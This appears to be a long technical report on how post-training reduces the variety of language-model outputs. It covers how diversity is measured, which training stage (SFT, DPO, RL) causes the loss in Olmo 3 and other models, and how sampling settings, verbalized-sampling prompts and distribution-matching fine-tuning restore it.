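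The table below shows how closely each automatic measure followed the votes of the group given the general instruction. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Measure | Correlation, all tasks | Correlation, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judges with the category's definition | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.70 |
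| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| File compression | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The judges did best overall, but on creative writing embedding distance beat two of the three judges. Each category had only 15 pairs, so small gaps within a category mean little. The judges were given the correct category for each prompt. Jain and colleagues left out the problems with one checkable result because the annotators lacked the mathematical skill to compare solutions. The study therefore doesn't test whether the judges can recognise two different methods of solving a mathematics problem.

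### Counting only acceptable answers

Quality-filtered diversity measures variety only among acceptable answers, because nonsense and errors are varied too. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tested this measure on programs, because a computer can check both whether a program works and whether it differs from another.

Shypula and colleagues asked each model to write 32 programs for each of 108 prompts. Each prompt described an input, such as a list of number groups, and the model could write any function that processed it. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs were different if their results differed on at least one input. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different acceptable programs divided by the total number written.

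This changed the ranking of preference-trained models. The table compares each kind of training with SFT on the programming tasks, in standard deviations.

| Measure | DPO compared with SFT | Reinforcement learning compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | −0.63 | −1.20 |
| Embedding distance | −1.52 | −2.29 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.39 | +2.49 |

The DPO gain in the last row is not statistically significant, so the reversal on programs is clear only for reinforcement learning. On 100 creative-writing prompts, both DPO and reinforcement learning beat SFT when the calculation included a language model's quality scores.

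Among working programs alone, the preference-trained models still repeated themselves more than the SFT models. They scored higher overall because many more of their programs worked. For example, an SFT model might write 32 programs, of which 10 work and are all different, and score 10/32, or 0.31. A preference-trained model might write 28 working programs out of 32, of which 16 are different, and score 16/32, or 0.50. The second model gives its user more distinct working programs to choose from, although more of its working programs are repeats. A developer needs the score over all answers to judge usefulness, and a score over acceptable answers alone to see whether training has made the model's answers less varied.

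Karouzos and colleagues separate these effects by calculating the mean embedding distance among all answers and then among only the correct ones. In the Olmo 3 family of open models, 83% of the diversity lost on an instruction-following test was also missing among correct answers, compared with 38% on a programming test.

The diversity score depends on the details of the filter. Shypula and colleagues also give a pairwise formula that, as printed, treats a working program and a broken one as different. If a model wrote 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken programs, 256 of the 496 pairs would count as different, for a score of 0.52. Dividing the number of distinct working programs by the total gives 1/32, or 0.03, which better reflects that the model wrote only one distinct working program. Their filter for programs is also lenient, since a program can run without doing anything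 useful. A reward model makes a stricter filter, but if it has learned raters' preference for familiar text, it may discard good answers for being unusual.

### NoveltyBench

NoveltyBench tests variety and quality together. It has 1,100 prompts that should draw different answers from different people. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues wrote 100 of them and selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same.

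A classifier applies the rule by sorting a model's ten answers to each prompt into groups, and the number of groups is the distinct score. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained the classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the rest. A second score, utility, also takes quality into account. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and an answer that repeats an earlier one gets zero. Later answers count for less, on the assumption that a user asks for another answer 80% of the time. The first answer has a weight of 0.224, the second 0.179 and the third 0.143. Ten different answers rated 8 would give a utility of 8, while ten versions of a single answer rated 8 would give 1.8.

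The benchmark's first results covered 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including these:

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

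Smaller models in a family usually gave more varied answers than larger ones. Llama 3.2 1B had the most distinct answers of all 20 models but a lower utility than GPT-4o, because many of its answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility. Eight of the benchmark's authors also answered the 100 prompts they had written, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so a broader group would probably have differed more.

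Researchers have since used NoveltyBench to test new training methods. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, uses its 100 handwritten prompts. However, small differences between models' scores deserve caution because the classifier makes many mistakes. The NoveltyBench paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. When Jain and colleagues compared the classifier with human votes, the correlation was only 0.13 on questions with many correct answers, a type that NoveltyBench includes. For a prompt such as "List a capital city in Africa", extracting the city's name and counting exact matches would be more reliable.

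Counting distinct answers can also miss an uneven distribution. The paper lists five of GPT-4o's rolls of an imaginary 20-sided die: 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. These include four distinct values, about what a fair die would give, but a fair die would produce five rolls this close together only about 1% of the time.

### How measures mislead

Wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less so. On creative-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that an Olmo 3 model's n-gram diversity score rose from 0.23 before post-training to 0.80 afterwards, while its mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who looked only at the n-gram score would conclude that post-training had made the stories more diverse. Part of the rise may come from less repetition within each story, which also raises the score, rather than from greater differences between stories.

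Garbled text distorts embedding-based and judge-based measures of diversity in opposite directions. As Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature, embedding distance kept rising even as the text became incoherent. Their language-model judge's ratings of diversity in content, perspective and surface form often dropped when the text was low quality. With these ratings, a method can appear to lose both quality and diversity at its highest temperatures on a quality–diversity curve. Shypula and colleagues point out that embedding models are usually trained on text written by people, so their distances may not be meaningful for text that no person would write. Filtering out unacceptable answers before measuring diversity reduces both errors.

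Answer length distorts n-gram scores, because longer answers have more chances to repeat a word. Suppose a model draws words evenly from a vocabulary of 1,000, and the score is the number of different words divided by the total. A sample of 100 words would contain about 95 different ones and score 0.95, while a sample of 1,000 words from the same model would contain about 632 and score 0.63. The raw number of different words would instead favour the longer sample. Karouzos and colleagues correct for length by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number that an even draw would produce, which would give both samples a score of 1. The correction is imperfect because real text does not use words evenly, so it also helps to compare answers of similar length. They included summarisation tasks partly because summaries vary little in length.

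### Too much variety

A higher diversity score is an improvement only up to a point, and finding that point requires a target. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September 2026, uses human answers as the target. Skobelev, Fithian and Han calculate the collision probability, which is the probability that two answers to the same prompt match, separately for the model and for people, and divide the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied, or over-dispersed.

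In the earlier survey on income inequality, the probability that two people give the same answer is 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.375. If a model gives the majority answer 99% of the time, two of its responses match with probability 0.98, which is 2.6 times the probability for people. If it picks each answer 25% of the time, two responses match with probability 0.25, which is 0.67 times the probability for people, so its responses are more divided than people's answers.

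Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was closer to the human level. The researchers then compared programs written by the models with people's solutions to programming exercises. Whole programs rarely match exactly, so they used the average similarity of the programs' structure instead. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were less varied than people, and both Qwen models were more varied, including the larger one, Qwen3.5-4B, which had been too narrow on the surveys.

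The programming result probably overstates useful variety. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to parse as valid Python, so some of the extra variety may come from different wrong solutions. One of the four models also produced enough valid programs for comparison on only 986 of the 2,647 exercises.

A model can have a ratio of exactly 1 and still represent people inaccurately. If it swapped the shares of the survey's most and least popular answers, giving "lower taxes on the wealthy" 55% of the time and "minimum wage" 10%, its collision probability would still be 0.375. A developer who wants the model to match a population's views also has to compare each answer's share with its share in the survey.

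## Finding the training stage at which variety is lost

A developer who finds that a model's answers are too alike still doesn't know what to change. The loss of variety could come from the examples used in SFT, from DPO or RLHF, or from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. To find out, the developer can run the same measurement on the base model, which has only had pre-training, and on the checkpoint (saved copy) from the end of each later stage.

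### Comparing checkpoints

Suppose the mean embedding distance between answers is 0.50 for the base model, 0.30 after SFT, 0.20 after DPO and still 0.20 after reinforcement learning. SFT removed 40% of the base model's distance, DPO removed 20% and reinforcement learning removed none. But DPO started from 0.30, so it removed a third of what was left. Both figures are worth calculating, because the share of the base model's distance understates the effect of later stages.

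The base model is the hardest checkpoint to measure fairly. It continues text rather than answering questions, so some of its variety is irrelevant, and its answers can differ greatly in length from those of later checkpoints. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) describes one way to compare four training stages of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. The base model receives the bare prompt, and the other three receive it in their own chat format. The diversity score depends on how well a second language model predicts each answer, and prediction gets easier as an answer goes on, so the researchers cut all answers to a prompt to the same length. This discards the later parts of long answers, which may contain more points of view.

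Which stage appears responsible for the loss of variety can also depend on how variety is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of complete answers.

### Early evidence about RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of training stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 posts and then with RLHF, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT.

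They found the same pattern in five sizes of an older model, OPT. In the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, the embedding distance between summaries of one post was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF. Between summaries of different posts, the distance was 0.73 for both versions. The RLHF model still adapted its summary to the post, but it wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given that post. In the smaller OPT models and in LLaMA, summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike.

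Kirk and colleagues tested whether the reward model alone was responsible for the loss of variety by using it to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, without any reinforcement learning. The summaries chosen this way varied from post to post about as much as the SFT model's own. The loss of this kind of variety therefore seems to come from the reinforcement learning rather than from the reward model's preferences.

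RLHF also beat SFT in two tests on unfamiliar inputs, one of the summarisers on news articles and one of a separate set of models on instructions with several steps. In both, GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer. On news articles, RLHF's score fell about as much as SFT's, so its advantage came from writing better summaries in general. RLHF lost much less than SFT only on the multi-step instructions. A small check with human judges found no advantage for RLHF. On 25 news articles, they preferred the RLHF and SFT summaries to the reference 30% of the time each, while GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time.

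Kirk and colleagues then varied β, the weight of the KL penalty, to see whether a stronger pull towards the SFT model would preserve its variety. Higher values reduced diversity and generally made the summaries worse. The formula for the optimal model does not fully explain this, because it implies that a large enough β would leave the SFT model unchanged. The result may reflect the values they tried or the way training proceeded, and it comes from one model on one task. Still, it is a reason not to rely on raising β to preserve variety.

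The diversity results cover only summarisation. Initial tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF, perhaps because the measures suit short texts and RLHF answers tend to be longer. The study also measured diversity only from SFT onwards, so its results don't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

### Three training lines from one base model

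Karouzos and colleagues did include the base model. In April 2026 they compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. The developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data and a checkpoint for every stage, and they trained three lines of models from the same base:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before answering. SFT used about 2.3 million examples from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
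- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO used about 260,000 pairs, and the reinforcement learning was the same as for Think.
- **RL-Zero** models went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. There are six, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

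The 15 tasks covered summarisation, programming, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety using n-grams, embedding distance, disagreement and the Vendi score. The table shows changes in embedding distance as a percentage of the base level, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
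|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7% | 93% |

By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers, and 16 from the final Think or Instruct model to about 1.8. Sampling settings do not explain the drop, because moving the base model from its recommended settings to the study's lowered its embedding distance by only 11%.

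Instruct training started from the Think checkpoint after SFT, not from the base model, and that checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Training on the Instruct SFT data reduced the loss to 38%, so this stage added variety. In training order, the average changes were −62, +24, −23 and −5 points. DPO therefore caused the largest drop within Instruct's own training, although the Instruct row of the table makes SFT appear responsible for more of the loss.

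The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are some of the changes for the two longer lines, again as percentages of the base level:

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
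| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

A developer working on stories would look first at the SFT data in either line. For news summaries, the Instruct line loses variety during DPO. Developers should therefore run the diagnostic on the tasks they care about, since a general benchmark could point to the wrong stage.

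### The effect of SFT data sources

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss of variety in Think to its two teachers. Suppose a base model draws evenly on ten plots for a story, while two teachers each always use a single, different plot. A model that imitates them perfectly will use only two plots, however many examples they supply. Adding more teachers would increase the variety only if they used other plots.

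The contrast with Instruct fits this explanation, but other differences could also account for it. The Instruct data leave out written reasoning and add examples of calling software functions, and training on them started from a model that SFT had already narrowed. Nobody trained one copy of a checkpoint on answers from two teachers and another copy on answers from ten, using the same prompts. Karouzos and colleagues say that Think lost more than Instruct at SFT on every task, but their table has two clear exceptions. Think lost less on instruction following (IFEval, 45% against 51%) and on general user requests (WildBench, 52% against 61%).

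The effect of DPO also seems to depend on the model it starts from. DPO removed about a tenth of the variety remaining in Think and more than a third of that in Instruct, so Think's smaller loss isn't only due to having less variety left to lose. The preference pairs also differed, so the study can't separate their effect from that of the starting model. The later changes of +4% and −5% under reinforcement learning are small, and each checkpoint comes from a single training run, so the changes may not recur.

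All of this evidence comes from one family of models at one size. A developer could separate the effects of data and method by training four models from the same base, one for each combination of two sets of SFT answers and two preference objectives. If the two sets of answers led to the same difference in variety under both objectives, that difference would be due to the data.

### Turning off the reasoning

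Think models might give similar answers because they reason before answering, rather than because of what they learned. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, which forced the model to answer at once. On school mathematics, the variety of answers, measured by embedding distance, barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052, while accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. Creative writing became slightly more varied, with embedding distance rising from 0.199 to 0.245, still far below the base model's 0.540.

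The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that suppressing the reasoning recovers no diversity. Their summarisation results don't fit that conclusion. On Reddit posts, suppressing the reasoning doubled the distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and the distance also rose sharply on both sets of news articles. But quality fell. On Reddit posts, a language-model judge preferred only 13% of the summaries to the reference, down from 38%. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from bad summaries, which the study did not filter out. Either way, a developer would gain little by switching the reasoning off.

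### How much of the loss was errors

The RL-Zero models stayed close to the base model in variety, but also in ability. On school mathematics, they answered 50% to 61% of questions correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In creative writing, the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the final Think and Instruct models.

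One RL-Zero model did become much better at programming. After longer training on code, it solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, at the first attempt. Its programs had an embedding distance of 0.439, higher than the base model's 0.411. But its correct programs were less varied than the base model's, with a distance of 0.071 compared with 0.123, a loss that couldn't be seen in the overall score.

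The table shows the same comparison for the final Instruct model. The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Test | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share of the loss also found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
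| MBPP (basic programming) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval nearly all the lost variety was wrong programs, while on IFEval most of it was variety among acceptable answers. These shares differ from those in the study's text, which gives 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure matches the share due to errors in the table above, so the study may have swapped that share with the one for working programs. Working MBPP programs also became more alike in structure, which supports the higher share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average structural difference between them fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think.

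The HumanEval figure is uncertain, partly because the base model produced few correct programs. Those probably came from the easiest problems, which leave little room for different solutions. This would lower the base model's diversity score and make the later narrowing look small. Comparing the checkpoints only on problems they can all solve would be fairer. HumanEval problems also overlap with the SFT data, by 22% for Think and 30% for Instruct, so the models may have memorised some solutions.

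The narrowing affects how much a user gains from asking again. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K, the base model's accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, while Think's stayed at 93%. On HumanEval, Think solved 88% of problems at the first attempt and Instruct solved 81%, but within 16 attempts Instruct solved 98% and Think 96%.

### Several views in one answer

Measured diversity can drop harmlessly when training removes errors, or when the trained model puts into one answer what the base model spread over several. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that these two changes explain most of the apparent loss. They distinguish distributional pluralism, where different views appear in different samples, from Overton pluralism, where a single answer presents several reasonable views.

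"Diverse preference learning for capability and alignment in language models" compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 short questions about disputed matters and 50 open-ended requests, drawing five answers to each. On the disputed questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, and the length of answers rose from 37 words to 412. The base model usually answered yes or no, whereas the chat model usually presented both sides, and did so consistently.

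Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that the chat model had lost. GPT-4 rated how fully a chat answer covered each base answer and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. However, the same model made both judgments, and the method would miss a useful idea if GPT-4 rated the answer containing it as unhelpful.

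Part of the gap in their study came from the base model's difficulty in answering at all. With three example questions and answers in its prompt, the base model became far more helpful without any training, and its answers became more alike. This accounted for about a third of the rise in overlap on the disputed questions and more than half on the open-ended requests. A developer running the diagnostic should therefore measure the base model both with and without such examples.

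The explanation works best for questions that one long answer can cover. A long answer doesn't help someone who wants ten different stories. The explanation also fits some models less well than others, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the disputed questions averaged only 98 words yet shared even more vocabulary, at 0.45. Lake and colleagues compared only the base and final models, so they cannot say which stage brought the views together. The Olmo 3 results limit the argument further, because most of the loss of variety on IFEval remained after Karouzos and colleagues removed the incorrect answers.

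### Choosing what to change

If variety among good answers drops at SFT, the developer should change the data first. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using several differently trained teacher models instead of one or two. A developer can also keep more than one good answer to each prompt. Retraining from scratch may not be necessary, since training on the Instruct data recovered about two-fifths of the diversity that Think's SFT had removed.

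Better SFT data may not be enough to preserve variety. After SFT, Instruct retained 24 points more of the base model's diversity than Think, but by the end of training it retained four points less. Karouzos and colleagues infer that data affect when a model loses variety more than how much it has at the end, although two lines of training are weak evidence that this holds generally.

If variety drops during DPO or RLHF, the remedy is to change the preference objective, as Soft Preference Learning does, or to choose preference pairs that favour good but unusual answers. To find out which change helps more, a developer can train two models from the same SFT checkpoint, one with a new objective and the old pairs, and the other with the old objective and new pairs.

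If the drop in diversity disappears once the developer counts only acceptable answers, training has mostly removed mistakes and there is little to repair. Otherwise, if the developer changes a stage, they have to rerun and measure every later one. In Olmo 3, DPO removed 4% of the base model's diversity in one model line and 23% in the other, so a later stage's effect in one training run is a poor guide to its effect in the next.

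## Trying sampling settings and prompts before retraining

A developer can make a finished model's outputs more varied by changing how the software samples tokens or what the prompt asks for. Both changes take much less effort than retraining, so the developer should try them first. Any new training method, including Soft Preference Learning, should also be compared against them, because retraining is wasted effort if a better prompt gives the old model the same variety at the same quality.

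### Why a higher token temperature degrades text

Suppose only three tokens can come next at each step of a story. A common good choice has a probability of 90%, an unusual good choice has 9.5%, and an error has 0.5%. A 200-token story then has a 37% chance (0.995^200) of containing no error. The table shows the results at other temperatures.

| Token temperature | Common good token | Unusual good token | Error | 200-token stories with no error |
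|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0.06% | 89% |
| 1 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 79.7% | 17.8% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 71.5% | 23.2% | 5.3% | 0.002% |

Between t = 1 and t = 1.5, the unusual good token becomes almost twice as likely, while the error becomes five times as likely. A higher temperature always increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor. The problem is worse in a real vocabulary, where thousands of tokens would be errors at any step. If 1,000 bad tokens shared the 0.5% equally, their combined probability at t = 1.5 would be 20%, compared with 2.5% for a single bad token.

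*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) estimates how few tokens are acceptable as the next one in a text. For each text, the researchers counted the tokens that make up 90% of a strong model's probability at the step where that count was highest. The typical count was 0.03% of the vocabulary for coding-competition programs and 3.9% for stories.

They then measured precision, the share of a model's answers that are plausible under a reference distribution, and recall, the share of that distribution that the model's answers cover. A small model trained on multiplication problems gained recall as the temperature rose, then lost all of it. For stories by Olmo-1B and competition programs by Llama 3.1 models, recall rose little or not at all before it fell.

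For programs, the paper defines precision as pass@1 and recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, so recall can rise just because first attempts get worse. On simple Python exercises, raising t from 1 to 1.6 lowered Olmo-1B's precision from 42% to 20% and raised its recall from 37 to 47 points. Pass@100, the sum of the two, fell from 79% to 67%. The size of that drop is approximate, because the paper's tables give conflicting figures for another model at a single setting.

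Verine and colleagues conclude that developers should train for recall, and they propose replacements for the usual SFT loss. One gives more weight to training tokens to which the model assigns low probability. At their usual setting, a token with a probability of 1% counts about five times as much as one with a probability of 50%. For Olmo-1B's stories, the best of the new losses raised recall from 8.9% to 12.6% and left precision almost unchanged. On the Python exercises, however, the new losses lowered Olmo-1B's pass@100 from 79% to between 55% and 76%, though they raised it from 48% to about 51% for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

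### Cutting off improbable tokens

Truncation removes the least probable tokens before each draw and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

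The table compares them on the step from the earlier example and on a more open step, where nine good tokens each have a probability of 11% and an error has 1%.

| Sampler | Step with one clear favourite | Step with nine good options |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | Keeps both good tokens | Keeps two of the nine good tokens |
| Top-k, k = 9 | Keeps the error as well | Keeps all nine good tokens |
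| Top-p, p = 0.95 | Keeps both good tokens | Keeps all nine good tokens |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | Keeps both good tokens (cut-off 9%) | Keeps all nine good tokens (cut-off 1.1%) |

No single k suits both steps, whereas top-p and min-p adapt to each one. At higher temperatures, top-p and min-p give different results if the software applies the temperature before filtering tokens. At t = 2, the two good tokens in the first step have a combined probability of only 94.7%, so top-p at 0.95 includes the error again. Min-p excludes it until the temperature passes about 2.26.

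*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists top-p and min-p among the remedies for lost diversity, but on their own these truncation methods can only remove options. When Verine and colleagues applied top-p at 0.9 to stories sampled at temperature 1, recall fell from 8.6% to 5.8%. They didn't combine top-p with a higher temperature, where truncation could help by reducing the loss of quality that comes with the extra variety.

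The benefits of min-p are also disputed. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites a critical analysis, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch. *Sampling More, Getting Less* traces lost variety to miscalibrated token probabilities. If a model ranks a bad token above a good one, any probability cut-off that keeps the good token also keeps the bad one.

Another option is to generate a large pool of answers and keep a varied subset. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports that this did not improve pass@k on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, at a matched temperature. The subset cannot be more varied than the pool, and generating the pool takes far more compute than choosing from it.

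### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to typicality bias and propose a prompt they call verbalized sampling. In the system prompt, they tell the model to generate five possible responses to each query, sampled at random from the full distribution, and to give the text and a numeric probability for each. In a variant, they request responses from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. The user's request, such as one for a short story about a bear, stays the same.

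Their explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. If the prompt asks for a joke, that reply is one particular joke, but if it asks for several jokes with probabilities, the reply is a spread of jokes that should resemble what the model saw in pre-training. As a check, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaged ten replies. The result closely matched how often each state appears in a public pre-training corpus (KL divergence 0.12), whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

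Three direct requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" each produced one about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced three different plots: a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

Zhang and colleagues tested the prompt on models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For poems, stories and jokes, they drew 30 answers to each of 100 prompts, in lists of five. Embedding distance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

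| Task | Direct request | Plain request for a list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Just asking for a list accounts for 93% of the gain for jokes but almost none of it for stories, so the wording about probabilities seems to matter more for stories.

Average distance can overstate the benefit of asking for a list. If a model returned the same five unrelated jokes in all six calls, the 30 answers would score 83% of the maximum, even though a user would have seen every joke after one call. Counting distinct correct answers avoids this problem. On 40 questions such as "Name a US state", verbalized sampling covered more of the valid answers than the other prompts, and nearly all its answers were correct.

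The prompt works better with stronger models. The larger GPT and Gemini models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. The plain list prompt and the standard verbalized prompt both lowered quality, though less in larger models. Variants that ask the model to reason first or to produce further lists in the same conversation improved quality in the larger models. Developers can lower the probability limit in the prompt to get more variety, or combine the prompt with temperature, top-p or min-p.

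Independent results are mixed. *PopGen* (2026), which generates varied populations of simulated agents, found that verbalized sampling consistently increased diversity in this task too. But when a stronger Pro model replaced a Flash model, the version with repeated requests in one conversation gained quality and lost some diversity, because later answers stuck to earlier themes. Generating extra candidates and filtering out the poor ones improved both quality and diversity.

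*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling is no better, and perhaps worse, than simply asking for all possible answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that models covered on simple questions when they could list up to 100 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
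| Plain request in the system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, but moving the request to the system prompt lowered scores by 4.5 to 16.5 points. A developer should therefore test a plain list in the user's message first. These questions have short factual answers, so the result doesn't show whether probabilities help with stories.

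### Whether variety survives in the weights

Verine and colleagues hold that temperature cannot replace training for coverage. Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude from Olmo 3 that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Zhang and colleagues argue that preference-trained models keep much of their variety. The three groups changed different things:

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Effect on variety |
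|---|---|---|---|
| Verine and colleagues | Temperature, and top-p in one test | The request | Recall rose little or fell |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Whether the model reasoned before answering | The request, temperature and top-p | Little useful variety returned |
| Zhang and colleagues | The request, and temperature in some tests | The model's weights | Much of the lost variety returned |

The clearest evidence that variety survives fine-tuning comes from Tulu 3, a family of open models with a checkpoint for each training stage. On poems, the 70-billion-parameter base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct requests, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30% at both stages. DPO had therefore made the model more likely to write its usual poem without removing its ability to write others.

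These findings are compatible because a model has a different distribution over answers for each prompt. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution for the current prompt, in which an unusual poem may have almost no probability. Asking for a list changes the distribution, and a second poem much like the first would be an odd continuation of a list. Karouzos and colleagues didn't ask Olmo 3 for lists, so their results don't rule out recovering diversity this way. But Tulu 3 still lacked a third of the base model's diversity, and poems are a favourable case for recovering it.

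Prompting is probably enough when a capable model writes short, open-ended answers and the application has the time and compute to generate several per request. If the user should see only one, the software can request five and pick one at random. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in simulated conversations about giving to charity, and the simulated donations came closer to those real people had made. Generating five answers takes roughly five times as many output tokens, which is hard to justify for long documents or applications that need fast replies. The case for retraining is stronger there, and also for small models or models whose users write their own prompts.

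### Fine-tuning on a target distribution

A developer who has many human answers to the same questions can try SFT on the individual answers, a modest form of retraining, before changing the preference objective. This teaches the model how often people give each answer. If 60% of the answers to a question are A and 40% are B, the loss is lowest when the model gives A 60% of the time. Preference training at β = 0.1 can instead turn the same split into 98/2.

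*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this on the four small Gemma and Qwen models whose answers it compared with people's. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The data came from 376 questions in the US General Social Survey, 53 in the World Values Survey and 44 in the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the model had to choose one of the listed answers.

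With more than about 3,000 examples, the median collision ratio came within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. The improvement also held against respondents whose answers were not used in training. But training on too little data could make a model worse. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level, but early in training its ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22, so its answers had become much too uniform.

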